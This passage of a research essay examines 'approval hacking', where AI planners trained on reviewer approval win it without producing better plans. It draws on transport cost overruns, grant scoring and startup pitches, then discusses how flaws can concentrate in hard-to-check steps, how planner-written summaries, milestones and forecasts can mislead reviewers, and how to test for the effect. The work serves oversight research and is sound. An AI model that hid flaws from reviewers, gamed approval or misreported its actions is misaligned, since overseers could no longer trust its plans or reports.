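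The condition "other things being equal" matters. Suppose a promoter says a railway will cost £100 million and it costs £140 million. If a rival with an honest estimate and the same benefits would have cost £160 million, approving the first railway was right despite the 40% overrun. If the rival would have cost £120 million, the misleading estimate led the government to build the wrong railway. The overrun is the same in both cases, and nobody knows what the rival would have cost because nobody built it. The records therefore show that approved projects disappoint, but they don't show that the worst projects get approved.

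Flyvbjerg and colleagues reject honest error as the main explanation for the overruns, because they would expect honest errors to include overestimates as well as underestimates, and to shrink with experience. But their sample contains only projects that went ahead, so the optimizer's curse could make even honest estimates look biased.

Suppose a government picks whichever of three equally useful projects has the lowest estimated cost. Suppose also that the projects' true costs typically vary by about a third, and that honest estimates miss by about as much, too high as often as too low. If costs and errors follow log-normal distributions, the chosen projects will overrun by about 28% on average, the same as the observed figure. About 75% of them will overrun, compared with 86% in the sample. Experience would not remove this bias unless it made the estimates more precise.

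This calculation shows that one-sided errors among approved projects are weak evidence of lying, though it doesn't show that the forecasters were honest. The interviews are better evidence, although they cover far fewer projects. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues consider lying the best explanation but acknowledge that they haven't conclusively proved it.

### Error, changes of plan or lies

Critics also dispute how to measure an overrun. Early estimates are rough, and projects change after approval. The Los Angeles Blue Line, a light-rail project, gained safer crossings, better sidewalks and new fences, so its final cost covered more work than the original plan included.

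The size of a measured cost overrun depends heavily on the starting point. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports an average overrun of 16.5%, with overruns about as common as underruns. Costs tended to rise between the decision to build and the start of construction, but during construction most projects came in below the estimate. An analyst who measured from the start of construction would therefore find no general problem with overruns. The estimate at the decision to build is the right one for judging reviewers, because they relied on it.

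In response to the point about changing plans, Flyvbjerg and his colleagues say that promoters often leave out safety and environmental work at first, knowing that somebody will have to add it later. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian hydroelectric project, argues that changes in scope are a known risk and that estimates should allow for them. This is a good argument for larger budgets, but it doesn't make every overrun a failure, since passengers on the Blue Line did get a safer railway.

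Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era*, attack the evidence more broadly. They argue that flawed methods produced the data used to attribute overruns to the planning fallacy, people's tendency to expect their own plans to go better than similar plans usually do. If they are right, optimism may explain much less than supporters of this explanation believe, but that wouldn't settle how often promoters misrepresent costs.

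The promoter's motives matter less for approval hacking than they do in this dispute. If low estimates win approval without making projects cheaper, they are an exploitable cue whether their author is lying, hopeful or copying what worked before. Changes of plan matter more, since the original estimate may have been sound if costs rose only because the public later asked for a better railway.

Some evidence suggests that promoters learn from approval. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013), a review of explanations for overruns, says that misrepresentation arises partly because managers learn that only very favourable forecasts get projects selected, and so supply them. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues note that American states receive most of their highway money by formula, while rail projects more often have to win a vote or a competition for grants. This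 might explain why estimates were less misleading for roads than for rail, but they call the idea speculative. Roads are also usually simpler to build, which could explain the difference.

### Grant scores that predict a little

Grant reviewers seem to have some ability to predict which projects will do well. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives each application a percentile score, where lower is better, and mostly funds applications in that order. An analysis of about 137,000 grants funded between 1980 and 2008 found that projects with better scores produced more papers, citations and patents. Among applicants with similar records, a score about ten points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer papers, so reviewers apparently noticed something in the applications that past achievements didn't reveal. The result hardly changed after controlling for applicants'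 earlier NIH grants, a rough measure of their skill at writing proposals.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because by then the NIH seldom funded anything worse. Within this group, the scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. A grant with more citations than the median had a better score than one with fewer 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

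Both findings can hold, partly because Fang and colleagues excluded the weaker applications, which are easier to tell apart from the best ones. The main reason is that a useful difference between averages can be nearly useless for choosing between two grants. In their data, citations fell by 9.6 for each point of worse score, so grants with a score of 5 would receive about 96 more citations on average than grants with a score of 15. But citations varied by about 600 among grants with similar scores. A reviewer comparing two applications can therefore hardly detect an average difference of 96, although an agency that funds thousands of grants gains a good deal from it.

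The analyses cover only funded grants, so they can't show how many good applications the NIH rejected. Citations are also an imperfect outcome measure, because they partly reflect later approval by other scientists in the field.

Still, grant scores seem to be more reliable than railway forecasts. One reason may be that the NIH asks reviewers to judge scientific merit and ignore the budget, so an applicant can't earn a better score by quoting a low cost. The reviewers are also experts who assess many similar applications.

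This doesn't rule out approval hacking. If all applicants learned the same persuasive habits, their proposals would look better than they were, but the reviewers could still rank them in roughly the right order. A funder that looked only at whether scores predict results would not notice that scores were inflated across the board.

Fang and his colleagues suggest that reviewers identify the top 20% of applications and that the NIH then choose among them at random or by its research priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council already used a lottery for one type of grant. With a lottery, applicants would gain little from polishing a proposal that was already good enough to enter. The same approach could work for plans, as long as reviewers can reliably exclude the bad ones.

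### Enthusiastic pitches and weaker companies

Investors offer a clearer example of an exploitable cue. Hu and Ma (2025), in *Persuading Investors*, studied videos of founders pitching to start-up accelerators, which invest small sums in young companies and support them. They found that passionate, warm pitches attracted more funding, but funded companies with such pitches later did worse.

In the working-paper version, Hu and Ma describe 1,139 pitch videos for five leading American accelerators, with a median length of 68 seconds. They used software to measure facial expressions, tone of voice and word choice, and combined the results into one positivity score. A one-standard-deviation increase in this score raised the chance of funding by 3 percentage points, from a base of 8.5%. The effect was about the same after they controlled for founders' education and experience. Among funded companies,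 those with more positive pitches grew more slowly, raised less venture capital and were less likely to survive.

Hu and Ma's preferred explanation for this is that investors set a lower bar for enthusiastic founders. A founder with a dull pitch then needs a better business to get the same money, so companies funded after dull pitches tend to be better. This pattern doesn't mean that enthusiasm harms a company.

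The evidence on performance is less certain than the evidence on funding. The accelerators funded only about 97 of the companies (8.5%), and few companies had been sold or listed on a stock exchange by the end of the study. Investors often make most of their money from a few great successes, so an investor might reasonably accept more failures for a better chance of a great success. However, Hu and Ma found no sign that positive pitches offered that better chance.

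They also ran an experiment with 102 management students, who each watched ten pitches, chose whether to invest and estimated each company's chance of success. When a pitch's positivity was one standard deviation higher, students rated a funded company's chance of survival 2 percentage points higher, but the actual survival rate of the funded companies was about 12 points lower.

Hu and Ma attribute 82% of the resulting bias to mistaken beliefs and the rest to a taste for positive pitches. The 82% figure compares the students with ideal investors who know that funded companies with positive pitches survive less often. By the paper's equations, the students' higher expectations explain only about 40% of the effect of positive pitches on their choices. The rest comes from the students preferring positive pitches among companies they thought equally promising. If reviewers of plans are similar,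 giving them better forecasts will remove only part of the advantage of an attractive plan.

Neither the videos nor the experiment shows that founders became more positive because positivity worked, so they don't demonstrate approval hacking. The same is true of Si and colleagues' study of research ideas.

### Forecasting from similar projects

Flyvbjerg's main remedy for forecasters who want to be accurate is reference-class forecasting. The forecaster finds a group of similar past projects, compares their results with their forecasts, and adjusts the new forecast accordingly. By design, the method leaves out most of the proposal's details, including the persuasive ones.

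Kahneman, whose research inspired the method, describes a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. Its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team continued anyway and finished after eight years.

For British rail projects, Flyvbjerg's method adds an uplift of 40% to the cost estimate if the funder accepts a 50% chance of an overrun, and 68% if it accepts only a 10% chance. The method's first practical use was for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh in 2004. Planners had estimated £320 million, and the method gave £357 million for a 50% chance of an overrun and £400 million for a 20% chance. These increases are smaller than the uplifts suggest, probably because the planners' figure already included an allowance for overruns.

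Flyvbjerg says that the method has proved more accurate than conventional forecasting, and cites psychological research in which people forecast better after answering simple questions about similar cases. This is encouraging, but the one-quarter increase in an Edinburgh estimate does not show that the forecast became more accurate. A stronger test would compare adjusted and unadjusted forecasts with the final costs of many projects, including some that the funder rejected because of the adjustment.

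Even an accurate adjustment to cost estimates may not help a funder choose among projects. Adding 40% to every rail estimate makes the budget more realistic and may lead the funder to reject some projects that no longer seem worth their cost. But it doesn't change which railway looks cheapest, and the promoter who understated costs the most keeps the advantage. Promoters who know about the adjustment could also lower their estimates further to offset it.

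Keeping a separate record for each proposer would reduce this problem. *Explaining Cost Overruns of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects using a Signalling Game* (2013) suggests collecting data on how companies have performed in past tenders. A funder could then adjust the figures more for a company that habitually underestimates than for an honest rival.

In the database example, a company could look up how often earlier migrations had needed a backup, and how often the backup had worked. The reviewer wouldn't have to think of a recovery test herself, because the record of failures would show that one was needed. But records from earlier planners may be a poor guide to a planner trained on approval, since that training may have made failures more common among plans that look the same.

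### What changes when the proposer is an AI planner

Like human proposers, AI planners can win approval long before the full results are known. The transport records show that proposers can keep winning approval this way for decades, even when their forecasts are plainly unreliable.

Human proposers have reputations to protect, and a court may hold them liable for fraud. These restraints appear to have been weak in infrastructure, where, according to Flyvbjerg and his colleagues, the penalties for excessive optimism are generally insignificant. They propose stronger penalties, including criminal ones for consistent or foreseeable errors, and suggest putting private money at risk. Private money offers limited protection, however, if promoters can pass the risk on to others. Investors in the privately financed Channel tunnel also received a misleading forecast.

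Human proposers and AI planners differ much more in how many attempts they get. Suppose adding a certain paragraph raises a proposal's chance of approval from 50% to 55%. By the usual statistical standards, a proposer would need verdicts on about 1,600 proposals with the paragraph and another 1,600 without it to detect the difference reliably. No railway promoter submits that many proposals in a lifetime. Promoters can still notice large, obvious effects, such as the advantage of low costs, and tell their colleagues about them. An AI planner could receive thousands of verdicts in one training run and learn small reviewer preferences that no human proposer would notice.

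A developer has more control over an AI planner than a government has over a promoter. The promoter gains from approval whatever the government does with its records. The developer can choose not to train the planner on approval, or can train it to forecast accurately, using past projects with known costs.

A promoter who fears a lawsuit in five years may write a more honest estimate today, but training on approval gives a planner no comparable reason to be careful unless the developer also penalises misleading estimates.

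## Which properties of a plan make approval easier or harder to exploit

A company can decide which kinds of plans to accept, even though it can't give its planner a reputation to protect. Some properties of a plan make it easier to win approval without improving the outcome, and others make it harder. Researchers have measured a few of these effects on plans, but the rest of the evidence comes from experiments on answers and code, or from argument alone.

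### One step that is hard to check

Reviewers are more likely to notice flaws in some steps of a plan than in others. An engineer can check a command for copying data by reading it, but can't tell from a document whether last year's backups still work.

Suppose a plan has ten steps and one flaw. Nine of the steps have a 90% chance of exposing a flaw to the reviewer, and the tenth has a 20% chance. If the flaw is equally likely to be in any step, the chance that it escapes is

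0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 17%

If the flaw is always in the weakest step, it escapes 80% of the time, although the reviewer is just as careful.

A planner can exploit the weakest step without knowing which step it is. Suppose its developer trains it on approved plans, and its next flawed plans have flaws in the same places as those reviewers just approved. The share of flaws that reviewers miss then rises from 17% to 43% after one round, 71% after two and 79% after three.

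This affects where a company should focus its effort. Raising detection in the nine easy steps from 90% to 99% cuts the escape rate for randomly placed flaws from 17% to about 9%, but leaves the rate for flaws in the weakest step at 80%. Raising detection in the weakest step from 20% to 60% cuts the random escape rate only to 13%, but halves the rate for flaws in that step to 40%. A company that tested its reviewers on ordinary mistakes might therefore improve the wrong part of its review.

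### Training models to be easy to check

There is some evidence that optimisation concentrates flaws in this way. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to solve grade-school maths problems in two roles. The model earned reward for convincing a much smaller model, the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong solutions in the sneaky role. Each round began with a new verifier, trained on solutions from the earlier rounds.

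Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. In later rounds, GPT-4 rated the parts of a sneaky solution as sounder on average, but the worst part remained bad. People working under time pressure became less accurate at judging these solutions, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

The game was mainly meant to make correct solutions easier to check, a quality Kirchner and colleagues call legibility. When they rewarded the model only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people with 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately. After several rounds of the game, people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those from before training, and more of the solutions were correct. The training used no human ratings, so what made solutions legible to a small model apparently made them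 legible to people too.

Training a model to make its solutions easier to check lowered its accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60% accuracy for a model trained this way in a prover-verifier game, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and a second, the translator, rewrite the solution to make it easier to check. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone. A single model trained to do both jobs reached only 22.3%, perhaps partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

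Neither team worked with plans, and both relied on problems with known answers. A developer could partly work around the lack of known answers by removing a step from a plan that experts consider sound and training a verifier to notice the omission. It would be harder to tell whether a translator had been faithful to a plan. In maths, the translator only has to keep the final answer, but a plan has no single answer to compare. A translator that made plan A for the database clearer by dropping the recovery test might look faithful.

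### Length and merged steps

A longer plan has more steps where a flaw can go unnoticed. If each step has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw and the reviewer notices half of all flaws, a nine-step plan has about a 20% chance of containing an unnoticed flaw and a fourteen-step plan has about a 30% chance.

But a longer plan also offers more chances to catch a mistake that affects several steps. Suppose a planner has misunderstood how the company stores its records, and the mistake shows in three steps. If the reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing it at each step, they will miss it 12.5% of the time, compared with 50% if it shows in only one.

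Extra detail helps only if the reviewer can take it in. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check the work of a web-browsing agent. Participants found its full list of steps long and repetitive, and they missed small but important errors. In a second study, which tested three shorter displays, participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the overall process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by saying the agent's process was reasonable. Participants in both studies were checking work the agent had already done, so the evidence on plans is indirect.

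Limiting the number of steps is not a safe remedy. Planorama's users already tended to prefer plans with fewer steps, and reviewers who can edit a plan may shorten it further. In He and colleagues' study of everyday tasks, participants deleted a step 394 times, added one 183 times and split one 126 times. On average, their edits made good plans slightly worse.

A planner can also meet a limit on the number of steps by merging them. One plan in that study combined two actions in a single step, and the AI executor left one out. The task always failed when people couldn't edit the plan, and succeeded 10 to 13% of the time when they could. Most people who couldn't edit the plan trusted it anyway. Requiring one action per step would probably help more than limiting the number of steps.

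### An untested assumption

A plan may depend on one assumption that the reviewer can't verify, for example that the old provider will export every record. This has the same effect as a step that is hard to check. However, a single test could show whether the assumption is true, if somebody identified it and ran the test.

Asking reviewers to look for a plan's assumptions seems to make them reconsider their ratings. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, people who had to identify an assumption behind an AI-written plan changed their rating of its readiness more often than the control group did (p = 0.03), but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks.

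Showing reviewers the agent's assumptions may not be enough to help them judge its work accurately. In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave twelve people a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster but were hardly more accurate overall. Worryingly, when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The study was too small to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy.

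A planner that writes its own list of assumptions could include nine harmless ones and leave out the one that matters, so the list would become a cue the planner could exploit. A company could reduce this risk by having somebody else write the list and requiring evidence for each assumption.

### Branches for contingencies

A contingency branch specifies what to do if something goes wrong, such as returning to the old provider if the move fails. Good branches make a plan more robust, but they are easy to write and companies rarely use them.

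Suppose 10% of migrations fail. If the fallback works 90% of the time, the company suffers a serious loss in 1% of migrations, compared with 8% if the fallback works only 20% of the time. The two fallbacks may look the same in the written plan, and a company that carries out four migrations a year will need its fallback only about once every two and a half years.

Training on approval could fill plans with contingency branches that reassure reviewers, whether or not the branches work. This seems plausible but is untested. For a migration plan, a rehearsal beforehand would show which branches work.

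### Dependence on the executor

A sound plan can fail because the agent carries it out badly. In another task that He and colleagues studied, the plan for booking a trip was correct, but the AI agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The task succeeded 3 to 6% of the time when the agent worked alone, and 22 to 23% when people could correct its actions.

The wording of a step can also affect how well people carry it out. Balepur and colleagues describe two similar plans for a question about the film director Andrew Stanton. The first included a step to find his "major films", and the second a step to find his "biggest box office hit". Users preferred the second plan, perhaps because it sounded more engaging. But five users typed "biggest box office hit" into the search tool, which returned an irrelevant page. Only 67% of users answered correctly with the second plan,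 compared with 100% with the first.

When the result depends heavily on the executor, approval of the steps predicts the outcome less well. Training a planner only on approval also does little to favor steps that a particular executor can manage, unless reviewers consider what that executor can do.

### Familiar methods and similar candidates

Reviewers may approve a method because they recognise it. Balepur and colleagues suspected this in the basketball question but didn't test it. Familiarity can also be a good reason for approval, since a company knows how often its usual method has failed. But a planner could present a risky variation as the usual method, and the reviewer might not check the details.

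Similarity between candidate plans also has mixed effects. If the plans are nearly the same, choosing the wrong one does little harm, but the reviewer is less likely to notice something they all leave out, and small differences in wording may decide the choice. The similarity may come from a search that the reviewer never saw. More varied plans make omissions easier to spot, but they also give a reviewer more opportunity to act on bad preferences.

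Software could help by showing the reviewer what each plan rules out. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, built a tool for formal planning problems, such as delivering packages with trucks that have limited fuel. A user can ask why a plan lacks some property, and the tool shows which other goals couldn't be met if the plan had it. In one example, if the blue truck visits the cafe, either a certain package can't be delivered or it can't share a truck with another package.

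A similar tool might show the database reviewer that no plan can include a recovery test and still finish in one weekend. She would then know that every one-weekend plan omits the test. But the tool can check only properties that somebody has defined, so somebody would have to think of the recovery test first. Eifler and Hoffmann reported encouraging results from a preliminary study, but its six participants were planning researchers from their own group who already knew the approach.

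### Who writes the summary and rationale

A planner can improve its summary without changing any actions, so the summary is probably the easiest part of a plan to optimise for approval.

The nearest evidence comes from software projects, where coding agents describe their code changes to the person who decides whether to accept them. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) cites earlier research that links description quality to acceptance. Careful programmers may write both good code and good descriptions, so this link doesn't show that good descriptions get bad code approved.

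Agents' descriptions of their code changes mostly seem reasonably accurate. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that the descriptions were generally similar in meaning to the changes. According to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), agents were better than people at describing individual edits but worse at summarising a whole set of changes. Their weakness at summarising matters more for plans, because a busy reviewer may read only the overall summary. Both studies used automatic measures of similarity, which could easily miss the omission of one important test.

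A reviewer who relies on the agent's own account can also miss simple mistakes. One of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants used the agent to order pizza and side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

A company could have a separate model summarise the actions without seeing the planner's rationale. It could also remove the rationale, but reviewers would then lose explanations like those that helped people judge plans in the comparison with a classical solver.

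### Early milestones

An early milestone, such as moving a hundred customers in the first week, can expose a bad plan while there is still time to change it. Its value depends on how much more often good plans reach it than bad plans do.

Suppose half of all plans are good, and 95% of the good ones reach a milestone. If 30% of the bad plans also reach it, then reaching it raises the probability that a plan is good from 50% to 76%. If 90% of the bad plans reach it, that probability rises only to 51%. A planner that chooses its own milestones and wins approval by reaching them would have an incentive to choose easier ones, which bad plans usually reach too.

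Reaching an easy milestone could also make reviewers less careful. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's programs were correct, some had a fault that automatic checks caught, and some had a fault that the checks missed. People readily recognised that a program was faulty when a check failed, but they often missed the fault when the checks passed, and remained highly confident. Some had run only generic tests, and others had seen evidence of the fault but misinterpreted it.

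The participants were checking code, but people may well treat a milestone the same way. Somebody other than the planner should therefore choose the milestones, and at least one of them should test the part of the plan that is hardest to check. For the database, that could mean restoring a backup in the first week.

### Reversibility

Being able to undo a plan limits the damage from a bad choice, but it doesn't help the reviewer make a better one. If she approves plan B, she makes the same mistake whether or not the company can return to its old provider.

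*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they work, because some actions are costly or irreversible and people can't reliably catch errors by reviewing outputs alone. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests AI supervisors in this role. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor can let the agent proceed or replace the action with another. It can intervene only once per run, and both missed mistakes and harmful interventions count against it. Counting both is sensible, because otherwise a supervisor could score well by interfering with agents that were about to succeed.

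Claims of reversibility can also be exploited. The company may have thirty days to return to its old provider, but discover only after eight months that its backups are useless. If reviewers relax whenever a plan claims to be reversible, they may approve more bad plans than before. Real reversibility can still improve the company's choice indirectly, by letting it try several plans on a small scale.

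### Separate tests and staged commitment

One advantage of plans over answers is that a company can often test one step before carrying out the rest, for example by restoring a backup on a spare machine. The result doesn't depend on how persuasively the planner wrote about backups. But steps that work separately can still fail together. A transfer of records and a nightly backup might both pass their tests, but if they run at the same time, the backup could contain only half the records.

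A company can also commit to a plan in stages. Suppose a migration costs £100,000 and the plan is bad. If the company spends the whole amount at once, it wastes £100,000. If it first spends £10,000 on moving a few customers, and this exposes the bad plan 70% of the time, the expected waste is

£10,000 + 0.3 × £90,000 = £37,000

The saving depends on what the first stage tests. Moving a few customers wouldn't reveal the problem with plan B unless somebody also tried to restore their data. A planner could also leave the most doubtful step until last, when the company has spent most of the money and is reluctant to stop. The company should therefore test that step as early as it can.

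Stages can also separate decisions from the work that depends on them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow in which an agent checks a plan for unresolved choices with important consequences before executing it. If it finds one, it must ask the user before doing any work that depends on the answer. The agent also reviews its results before reporting them. These checks could catch unintentional ambiguities, but the agent does them itself, so it may miss the same problems it missed when planning.

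### Predictions that somebody scores later

A plan is about future events, so a company can ask the planner for predictions and score them later. For example, the planner could state the probability that a test restore will recover every record.

A common penalty for such forecasts is the Brier score:

(stated probability − result)²

The result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An honest forecast has the lowest expected penalty. If the real chance is 70%, a planner that states 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21, while one that states 95% has 0.27, and the difference between the two penalties is the square of the exaggeration.

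The planner still has a reason to exaggerate if optimistic forecasts win approval. Suppose each percentage point added to a forecast raises the planner's reward from reviewers by 0.004, and the company subtracts the Brier score from that reward. The planner then maximizes its expected reward by exaggerating by 20 points. If the company makes the penalty four times as heavy, the best exaggeration falls to 5 points. A heavier penalty therefore reduces the exaggeration but never eliminates it.

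The company could remove this incentive by hiding the forecasts from the reviewers, but then the reviewers couldn't use them. It could instead correct the forecasts for the planner's past exaggeration before showing them to reviewers, and keep the correction up to date.

Predictions about single steps provide evidence faster than final outcomes. If each plan has fourteen steps, four migrations a year produce four final results but 56 scored predictions. However, the company can score only the plans it carries out, and reviewers are likely to choose plans with optimistic forecasts. A planner that chooses which questions to answer may also avoid difficult ones. For plan B, the most useful question is whether a restore will work, and the company can score that prediction only if somebody tries a restore.

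The table shows how each property is likely to affect the risk of approval hacking. "Measured on plans" means researchers observed people's judgements or the results of plans. Nobody appears to have measured how any of these properties changes a planner during training on approval.

| Property | Effect on risk | Main reason | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that are easy to check | Lowers it, if no step is much weaker than the rest | Training can concentrate flaws in the weakest step | Inferred from answers |
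| Greater length | Mixed | More places to hide a flaw and more places to catch one | Preferences measured on plans; effect on flaws argued |
| One hard-to-check assumption | Raises it, unless somebody tests the assumption | The whole plan can fail at a point the reviewer can't judge | Response to prompts measured on plans; effect on risk argued |
| Dependence on the executor | Raises it | Approval of the steps is a weaker guide to the outcome | Failures measured on plans; exploitation argued |
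| Contingency branches | Mixed | They can prevent losses, but are easy to write and rarely used | Argued |
| Early milestones | Lower it if others choose them; may raise it if the planner does | They allow correction, but easy ones reassure reviewers | Inferred from code |
| Reversibility | Little direct effect | It limits damage without improving the choice | Argued |
| Familiar method | Mixed | Recognition can replace checking, but a track record is useful | Suggested by individual plans |
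| Similar candidates | Mixed | A wrong choice matters less, but shared omissions are harder to notice | Argued |
| Summary and rationale by the planner | Raises it | Better wording can win approval without better actions | Inferred from code |
| Separately testable steps | Lowers it | Test results don't depend on persuasion | Argued |
| Staged commitment | Lowers it if doubtful steps come early | Results arrive before the company has spent everything | Argued |
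| Scored predictions | Lowers it | Exaggeration carries a penalty | Argued |

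## How to test for approval hacking in plan selection

To find out whether approval hacking carries over to plans, researchers would have to train a planner on approval, show its plans to people who had no part in the training, and carry out both the chosen and the rejected plans. Different teams have done parts of this, but no study published by early October 2026 appears to have done all of it.

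### Studies that come close

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) came closest to this kind of test in how it carried out the proposed plans. Six language models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed small follow-up experiments in sets of five. For each experiment, the model that proposed it set a threshold for the result it predicted and estimated the chance of passing it. The model also ranked the five experiments in each set. A separate AI executor tried to carry out all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, without knowing who had proposed them or how they had been ranked. Three models judged the results.

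The proposers' first choices matched the judges' favourites more often than random picks would. But Kanke found no evidence that these choices did better than taking the experiment each proposer had written first. Any test of plan selection should include that baseline, since it takes no extra work.

No human reviewers took part in these experiments, and nobody trained the proposers on approval. Goel and colleagues trained a planner on a model grader's approval, and experts preferred its plans, but nobody carried the plans out. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a planner on the results of its proposals, without any reviewers.

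An easy first test would combine this existing work. Goel and colleagues already have plans from before and after training, along with experts' choices between them. When all the experts who compared a pair agreed, they favoured the trained model's plan in 31 pairs and the original model's in two. An automated executor could carry out both plans in each of these 33 pairs, or at least in the pairs whose plans are small enough for it. So few pairs would reveal only a large difference in results, but no one yet knows whether even a large difference exists.

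### Planners with the same starting point

In a full experiment, all the planners should start from the same model. The researchers collect people's comparisons of plans, fit a reward model to them and train one copy of the planner on its scores. They train a second copy for equally long on the measured results of its plans and leave a third unchanged. The outcome-trained planner is there to show whether training makes failures harder to spot whatever the reward, like the correctness-trained model in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

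The untrained planner may already have persuasive habits from earlier RLHF. The researchers could measure these habits by adding a version of the planner from before RLHF, though its plans might be too poor for a fair comparison.

The people who judge the final plans need to be different from those whose ratings trained the planner. Wen and colleagues took their task-specific ratings of answers from people in an earlier study, but they modelled the programming reward on how their own evaluators worked. The programming result therefore shows that a model can learn to get past a particular group's habits. Testing with new reviewers would show whether what a planner learns works on people in general.

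Saving the planner at several points during training would also help. Goel and colleagues saw no clear signs that their planner was exploiting its grader until after about 120 steps, so a test at step 100 could have missed the problem. If training on approval causes the effect, the effect should usually grow as training continues.

Training a planner on outcomes can reduce the variety of plans on a menu. The planner that Si and colleagues trained proposed ways to improve the training of language models and earned more reward when a proposal worked better. Its average result improved but its best result didn't, because it settled on a few ideas that were easy to carry out. In one of the two settings, 51 of the 128 proposals in the first batch were versions of two common ideas, and by the end 119 were. Fifty plans from such a planner offer much less choice than fifty distinct plans would, so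 the researchers should report how many distinct plans each menu contains.

### Menus of 2, 10 and 50 plans

For each task, each planner writes fifty plans. The researchers draw ten of them at random for the medium menu, and two of those ten for the small one. The same fifty executions provide results for all three menu sizes.

Larger menus also tire people. At two minutes per plan, reading fifty takes an hour and forty minutes, and many reviewers will skim. A bad choice from a large menu could therefore come from misleading plans or from fatigue. To separate the two, the researchers could have other reviewers rate the same plans one at a time. If the highest-rated plans in each menu turn out well but the plans people pick from the full menus don't, the menus were probably too long to read properly.

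The order of the plans should be random for each reviewer. Otherwise, if the planner happens to write its best plan first, careless reviewers who just pick the first plan would look skilled.

### Feedback at once, late or never

Each reviewer works through a series of tasks. Some reviewers learn how the chosen plan turned out right after each choice, some learn ten tasks later, and some never learn. All of a reviewer's plans should come from one planner, so that the reviewer can notice its habits.

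This would show whether feedback helps reviewers resist being misled by a planner. To learn whether missing feedback also changes the planner, the researchers need a second round. They train three new planners, each on one group's ratings from late in the series, and test all three on new reviewers who get no feedback. If missing results strengthen the incentive to please reviewers, the planner trained on ratings from people who never saw a result should have the highest false positive rate.

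Crossing three planners with three menu sizes and three kinds of feedback gives 27 combinations, not counting the second round. With so many comparisons, some will look striking by chance. The researchers should therefore name one main comparison in advance. The obvious one compares the approval-trained planner with the untrained planner when reviewers judge plans one at a time, with no feedback.

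### Carrying out every plan

One executor carries out all the plans under the same limits. It receives one plan at a time, with no information about which planner wrote it or whether anybody approved it.

Results can depend heavily on which model executes the plans. Si and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet propose improvements to a training method. When Claude carried out its own proposals, 84% produced a valid result, but only 42% did when GPT-5 carried out the same proposals. An executor built on the same model as the planners could therefore make their plans look better than they would with a different executor. This would raise all three planners' results at first, but it might also favour whichever planner training had changed least.

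The researchers also need to decide in advance what counts as success. In Kanke's study, the proposers decided this for themselves. The predicted result occurred in 25% of the sound experiments proposed by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and in 52% of those proposed by Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The GPT models usually required one end of a confidence interval to pass the threshold, which is stricter than requiring the average to pass, so the difference doesn't mean that the Claude models had better ideas. On one paper, four proposals tested the same claim, and reviewers thought all four results supported it. Three proposals required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed. Training a planner to pass thresholds it sets itself would teach it to set low ones.

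The planner must not be able to change the measurement either. Kanke deleted the results the executor submitted and reran its evaluation on a new machine. Si and colleagues fixed their evaluation settings because, several times during development, a proposal had altered the trained model so that it had access to the words it was supposed to predict.

### Three measures

The most direct measure compares the trained planner with the untrained one:

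excess approval = change in approval − change in success

In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report results for agents that learned to operate a computer, with three different model judges supplying the reward. The judges' approval rose by 25.0, 4.2 and 2.9 percentage points more than verified success. The judges evaluated completed work rather than plans, and no people were involved, but the spread suggests that excess approval depends heavily on the judge.

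Excess approval can be below zero even when training has made failing plans much more convincing. Suppose half of the untrained planner's plans succeed, and reviewers approve 80% of the successful plans and 45% of the failing ones, for an overall approval rate of 62.5%. After training, 60% of plans succeed. Reviewers still approve 80% of the successful plans but now approve 60% of the failing ones, so overall approval rises to 72%. Approval has risen by 9.5 points and success by 10, so excess approval is -0.5 points.

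The false positive rate among failing plans detects approval hacking. The researchers should calculate it only on tasks where both planners' plans failed, as Wen and colleagues did.

The last measure applies to menus:

regret = outcome of the best plan available − outcome of the chosen plan

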